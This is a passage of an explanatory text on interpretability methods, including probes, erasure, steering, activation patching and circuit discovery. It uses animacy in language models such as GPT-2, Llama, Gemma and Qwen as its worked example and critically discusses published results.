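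They also found that the penalty affects which features a probe relies on. They trained logistic regressions with different penalties, all with at least 98 per cent accuracy on the training data, and compared the 30 most heavily weighted features in each with those of a probe trained without a penalty. The overlap, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, fell from 0.62 to 0.43 and then to 0.07 as the penalty increased. Similarly accurate probes can point in different directions, so a researcher who finds no effect from steering with one should try others.

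Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction from the model's output instead of from labels. It uses the same swap as for "hammer" and "nurse", but adjusts the direction until the swap makes the model answer the first sentence as it would the second. The direction then affects the output by design, at least on the training sentences.

A direction learned with distributed alignment search (DAS) may still fail on new words. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used DAS on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked". That sentence is complete, but if "that" replaces "who", it needs an object such as "her". Pythia 1B, the model in their main experiments, has to connect "who" with the missing object. The learned directions worked on new sentences built from the training vocabulary but not on sentences with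 entirely different words. Activation patching, which copies a whole internal state from one run into another and requires no training, gave consistent results with both vocabularies.

Researchers should test an intervention, like a probe, on words they did not use to fit it. If they learn a direction that makes the model treat "hammer" like "nurse", they should check whether the same direction also makes it treat "bucket" like "pilot".

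### When an intervention has no effect

A null result doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the property, because it can have several other explanations. One is that the information is also stored elsewhere in the model. In "The hammer by the door", attention in the early layers may have copied the hammer's animacy to "by", "the" and "door" before the researcher erases it from "hammer" in layer 16.

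Later layers can also rebuild what a linear erasure has removed. Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech from each of BERT's layers in turn, then trained new probes on the layers above. When they erased that information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, the new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they erased it from the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use, so the later layers may have recovered the parts of speech from non-linear traces or from other tokens.

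The choice of layer matters. Erasing information about where phrases end from BERT's last layer did not reduce its accuracy, but erasing it from layer 6 did when the word being predicted was masked. BERT may use this information in its middle layers but not in its last.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found differences between what probes can decode and what affects the answer in a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches, computes a hidden state for each, and computes its answer from an extra token called CLS. They trained linear probes to predict the total count from single hidden states, and used activation patching to test whether those states affected the answer.

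In the last layers, a probe could predict the count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the state of a single patch containing a shape, but replacing that state with one from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes on such patches were less accurate, but replacing the patches' states had a strong effect on the answer. When the researchers replaced the state of a shape in a one-shape image with the state of the same shape from a two-shape image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Probes on the CLS token reached over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing its state changed the answer only in the last layers.

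This is partly because the model's answer depends only on the CLS token after the last layer, so the other tokens' final states can't affect it. Similarly, in a language model, a noun's state after the last layer affects only the prediction of the next token, because attention uses states from earlier layers. Even if an animacy probe does well on the final state of "hammer", that state can't influence the prediction of a verb three words later.

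The low accuracy in the middle layers is less certain evidence, because more training images might have raised it. Each probe was trained on about 750 of the 1,000 images, which isn't many for telling ten counts apart in 768 dimensions. Patching also replaces the whole hidden state, so its effect could come from information that no linear probe for the count would detect.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small, two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ), with 20 or more bracket types. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had to work out.

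Linear probes on the second layer partly predicted how deeply nested each position was (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth) and, less well, how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure (0.35). Removing the depth directions made no difference to the harder versions of the task. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 1.5 points, compared with 48.5 points for eight random directions. By contrast, preventing the model from attending to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection.

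The type of a closing bracket depends on which bracket is open, not on how many are open, so the result for depth is less surprising than it seems. The type of the open bracket is a better test. A probe identified it from the hidden state with 100 per cent accuracy, but removing the probe's direction harmed performance far less than blocking the attention connection did.

Sharma and colleagues also removed the distance and depth probes' directions from the vectors that the model uses to decide where to attend. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas removing the directions from the hidden state had a weak effect. They did not compare the fall in attention with the effect of removing random directions, so some of it may be general damage. But the result suggests that a model can use a direction at one stage that appears useless at another, which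 limits what one can conclude from their other results.

In a follow-up with simple English sentences, the same kind of model had to make a verb agree with its subject. A probe identified whether the subject was singular or plural with at least 99 per cent accuracy. In three of four models, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The fourth model also used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers. If they had studied only that model and blocked only the second layer, they could have concluded that the connection didn't matter.

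If erasing animacy doesn't change the verb preference, the researcher should therefore repeat the erasure at earlier layers, at several layers together, and at the tokens after the noun. If S still differs by 5.5 between "nurse" and "hammer" after these erasures, and they removed linear animacy information from held-out nouns too, the verb preference probably doesn't depend on a linear animacy feature in those states. It could still depend on a non-linear feature, or on separate associations between each noun and its usual verbs.

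### What it takes to represent animacy

A hidden state may not represent animacy even if it carries information about animacy and the model uses that information. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for a model's internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

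Probes on held-out nouns give evidence about the first condition, and erasure gives evidence about the second. The third condition, that a representation can be wrong, comes from an old problem in philosophy. A map can show a bridge that isn't there, but smoke can't misrepresent fire, even though it carries information about it. If a hidden state represents "hammer" as inanimate, it should also be possible for it to wrongly represent "hammer" as animate, and for the model to make the corresponding mistakes.

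Steering can produce such a case artificially. Suppose moving the hidden state for "hammer" along w makes the model predict that the hammer will sneeze, hesitate and apologise, but leaves its predictions about the hammer's weight and price unchanged. Then the model is treating the hammer as animate, much as a reader who had misunderstood the sentence would. If steering only makes the text incoherent, the condition isn't met.

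A model can also misrepresent a word without any intervention. In sentences where Giulianelli and colleagues' network chose the wrong verb, their probes did worse than chance at the words after the intervening noun, as expected if the network had switched to the wrong grammatical number. A researcher studying animacy could look for ordinary sentences in which "surgeon" falls on the inanimate side of the probe's boundary, and check whether the model then gives verbs like "rusted" a higher probability than after other mentions of surgeons. Moving the hidden state back across the boundary should then correct the prediction.

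## Tracing animacy through the components of a model

Researchers use erasure and steering to test whether a direction found by a probe affects the model's output. They can also start from a behaviour that depends on animacy and work back to the components and connections that cause it, which together form a circuit. Punzo and colleagues searched for such a circuit in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They studied the choice between nouns like "engineer" and nouns like "storm" after "The bridge was inspected by the" or "The bridge was flooded by the".

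### Measuring which noun a verb calls for

For each of ten subject areas, such as vehicles and cooking, GPT-5.4 generated 20 nouns to replace "bridge", ten verbs for human actions, and ten verbs for the actions of natural forces or other inanimate causes. Combining them gave 20,000 pairs of prefixes. Punzo and colleagues kept the 9,532 pairs that another language model rated as plausible and whose noun and verb were single tokens in all four models.

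No single next word is correct, so they compared two lists of 400 to 450 nouns, one for people and one for inanimate things. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. For each prefix they computed

m = (average logit of the animate nouns) − (average logit of the inanimate nouns).

The conversion to probabilities divides by the same total for every token. This total cancels in the subtraction, so m is also the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two lists. If m is 1, animate nouns are typically about 2.7 times as probable as inanimate ones. Averaging over the lists prevents one apt word, such as "captain" after a sentence about a ship, from determining the result. It also gives each of the hundreds of nouns that hardly suit the sentence the same weight as each of the few that do.

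A model passes a pair if m is positive after "inspected" and negative after "flooded". Each of the four models passed a little under half of the pairs, and mostly the same ones. All four passed the same 3,076 pairs, whereas about 485 would be expected if their results were unrelated, so success depends heavily on the words in the pair. Some pairs are also debatable. "The program was encrypted by the" and "The appeal was blocked by the" are both treated as requiring an inanimate noun, although a programmer or a judge would fit.

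### Copying connections from one run to another

Each attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, and every head and MLP adds its output to the running vector. Apart from some rescaling, the input to a component v is therefore the sum of the outputs z of all the components u before it:

x_v = Σ z_u.

Because this is a sum, a researcher can change what one component, u, contributes to another, v, without changing what u contributes to the rest. The path from u to v is called a connection.

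Punzo and colleagues ran the model on both prefixes and saved the values on every connection. They then ran it on "flooded" again, but on some chosen connections they put in the values from the "inspected" run. This is activation patching, applied to connections instead of whole hidden states. The measure of success is

faithfulness = (m_patched − m_flooded) / (m_inspected − m_flooded).

Suppose m is 1.2 after "inspected" and −0.8 after "flooded". If patching the chosen connections raises the second value to 0.9, faithfulness is (0.9 + 0.8) / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.85, so these connections carry 85 per cent of the verb's effect. A value of 0 would mean they carry none of it. The reported figures are averages over many pairs.

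Faithfulness concerns only the difference between the two runs. The components that predict a noun after "the" function the same way in both, so patching can't detect them. A circuit found by patching therefore couldn't complete sentences by itself.

Testing connections one at a time would take too long. Qwen 3 4B has roughly 690,000, so testing each of them on 500 pairs would need about 345 million runs. Punzo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It estimates the effect of patching the connection from u to v as

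(z_u in the "inspected" run − z_u in the "flooded" run) · g,

where g is the gradient of m, meaning how fast m changes when each number in v's input changes slightly. A gradient from one run alone can mislead. If m has levelled off there, g is close to zero even though the whole change from "flooded" to "inspected" matters. The method therefore averages g over several points between the two runs.

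They ranked the connections on 500 pairs, then patched more and more of them, starting from the top, until faithfulness reached 0.85.

### Large circuits with a small core

These are the results on the remaining pairs. The last column comes from the reverse experiment, in which they ran the model on "inspected" and replaced the values on the 20 highest-ranked connections with those from "flooded".

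| Model | Connections in the circuit | Faithfulness | Correct preference | Faithfulness without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 94.0% | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 98.1% | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 97.3% | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 97.6% | 0.015 |

Qwen's circuit contains 1.74 per cent of the model's connections, compared with 7 to 13 per cent in the other models. It is still the second largest circuit by number of connections, although Punzo and colleagues call it much smaller than the others. Random sets of connections of the same size and similar makeup recovered almost none of the effect in any model, and repeating the search with other samples of 500 pairs produced largely the same circuits.

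The circuits are localised only to a degree. GPT-2's circuit leaves out most of the connections but still includes 109 of the model's 158 components, counting its input and output. The circuits are also larger than those other researchers have found for tasks such as naming a country's capital. Punzo and colleagues attribute their size to animacy, since choosing a noun draws on word meanings, the plausibility of events and expectations about who does what. The metric may also contribute, because moving the average of several hundred nouns could require more connections than making one capital city more likely.

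The last column shows that without the top 20 connections, Qwen's faithfulness is only 0.015. In the example, that would take m from 1.2 to −0.77, almost exactly its value after "flooded". Removing other sets of 20 connections, ranked between 21st and 200th, left faithfulness at 0.58 or higher. When the researchers deleted the top 20 and repeated the search, they found no other circuit that could perform the task.

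Replacing the values on 20 connections can disable a circuit of thousands, probably because some of the 20 are at the start of the model. One of the highest-ranked runs from the input vectors to the MLP in the first layer. The two prefixes differ in only one word, the verb, so replacing the values there is close to replacing the verb itself. If this explanation is right, the same connections might be just as necessary for distinguishing "The bridge was inspected by the" from "The bridge was blessed by the", where the next noun should be a person in both cases. Punzo and colleagues' transfer tests all concern animacy, so they don't establish whether the core is specific to it.

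Punzo and colleagues also dropped every pair on which a model failed, as they acknowledge, so the circuits can't explain the failures on the other half of the data. Nearly all the pairs they kept were clear successes. In GPT-2, for instance, only 21 of the 4,721 had a difference in m of 0.5 or less between the two prefixes.

### New prefixes and new nouns

A circuit, like a probe, may work only on the words used to find it. The 20,000 original pairs contain at most 100 verbs of each kind, so 500 randomly chosen pairs will include nearly all the verbs in the evaluation pairs. Punzo and colleagues say future work should use stronger tests, including a split with no shared words.

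They also tested the circuits on new prefixes and new targets. The 1,000 new prefixes, such as "Amanda was respected by some", came from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs. For the new targets, they replaced the two lists of nouns with a list of people's names and a list of names of places, organisations, products and works, and dropped the final "the" from the prefixes. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each circuit had the correct preference, with the full model's percentage in brackets.

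| Model | New prefixes, same nouns | Same prefixes, names | New prefixes, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95 (85) | 69 (100) | 5 (86) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 (89) | 89 (100) | 17 (94) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 (92) | 83 (100) | 47 (84) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 (84) | 79 (100) | 52 (94) |

When the researchers changed only the prefixes, the circuits in GPT-2 and Llama did as well as the full models, Gemma's did somewhat worse and Qwen's failed. When they changed only the targets, all four circuits were right most of the time, though faithfulness fell to between 0.53 and 0.91. The full models score 100 here because the researchers again kept only the pairs that those models passed. A new search using the names found circuits that shared 63 to 94 per cent of their connections with the original ones, compared with at most 13 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers changed both prefixes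 and targets, the circuits failed, although the full models still preferred the correct answer in 84 to 94 per cent of cases.

Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits capture part of how the models process animacy and that other parts of the models account for the rest. That may be right, but the scores in the last column are odd. Every BLiMP prefix in this test should be followed by a word for a person, so a circuit that always ranked words for people higher would score 100 and one that always ranked words for things higher would score 0. GPT-2's circuit scores 5 per cent, so it ranks words for things higher nearly every time instead of choosing at random. A constant shift towards those words would have this effect even if the circuit's output still depended on the verb. A shift in the other direction could explain how the same circuit beat the full model in the first column. Testing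 pairs of new prefixes, one for each kind of verb, would show whether the circuit has lost the information or is only biased.

### Early information and late preferences

Punzo and colleagues plotted the hidden states at the verb, taken just before the first layer, along the two directions in which they varied most. The most relevant result for probing is that verbs calling for people and verbs calling for inanimate causes formed clearly separate groups in all four models.

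At that point, the hidden state is essentially the fixed vector the model looks up for "inspected", so the finding is close to a finding about static word vectors. A linear probe would probably do well there too, although a plot is weaker evidence than a score on held-out verbs.

The model has not yet turned this information into a preference among nouns. Apart from rescaling, a token's logit is the product of the last hidden state and the token's output vector, and the last hidden state is a sum of the components' outputs. Each component's direct contribution to m is therefore

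z_u · (ā − ī),

where ā is the average output vector of the animate nouns and ī that of the inanimate ones. The first layer's MLP is among the most important components in every model's circuit, but by this measure it contributes little. The largest contributions come mostly from later MLPs. A probe could thus get a perfect score on the verb before the first layer, while the preference for "engineer" over "storm" depended on processing that had yet to happen.

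The attention heads attend to much the same positions whichever verb is present, so the difference seems to lie in the information they carry. The route is clearest in Llama, where early heads at "by" attend to the verb and a head in the last layer at "the" attends to "by". If this is the main route, a probe for the type of verb should succeed at "by" within a few layers but at "the" only near the last layer. Gemma shows only part of this pattern, and Qwen shows no clear route. Punzo and colleagues call their account of the components' roles preliminary.

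The relevant difference between the verbs may also be harm rather than animacy. In the examples that Punzo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, all twelve verbs for inanimate causes describe harm, damage or loss ("crushed", "flooded", "deleted"), while the verbs for people are mostly neutral or helpful ("designed", "audited", "rescued"). A circuit that detected damage and favoured words like "storm" would handle such pairs well. Researchers could test this with verbs for harm that people do, such as "robbed" and "sabotaged", and with harmless verbs that suit inanimate causes, such as "warmed" and "illuminated".

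### From verbs back to nouns

Even a circuit that tracks animacy in these sentences wouldn't show that the model uses the direction found by a noun probe. In "The bridge was inspected by the", the two runs first differ at the verb, which comes after the noun. The hidden state of "bridge" is therefore identical in both runs, and copying it from one to the other has no effect. The search would give connections at that position a score of zero even if the model relied heavily on the bridge being inanimate.

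The circuit concerns the kind of noun that a verb leads the model to expect, whereas a noun probe detects the animacy of a noun already in the text. Punzo and colleagues also limited the animate class to people and used a single passive template. They say their results don't establish that the same computation handles animals, personified objects like the peanut in love, or active sentences.

According to Punzo and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Animacy Effects on Structure Choice in GPT-2* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2026) identified attention heads in GPT-2 small through which animacy affects the choice between active and passive. In the relative clauses that Li and colleagues had used in 2025, such as "the sandbag that the woman is punching", the noun comes first, so its hidden state can influence the structure that follows. Heads that carry such an effect must get information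 about the noun, but identifying them doesn't show whether they read it along the probe direction, along another direction, or as separate facts about men and sandbags.

To find out, a researcher could combine patching with a probe. One run would use "The nurse by the door" and the other "The hammer by the door", and m would compare verbs for animate things with verbs for inanimate ones. The researcher would first copy the whole hidden state of "nurse" into the "hammer" run at one layer, then copy only its position along the probe direction w. If faithfulness were 0.9 for the whole state and 0.6 for w alone, w would carry about two thirds of the noun's effect on the verb. If the values were 0.9 and 0.02, nearly all of the effect would come from other parts of the hidden state, even if the probe sorted held-out nouns well.
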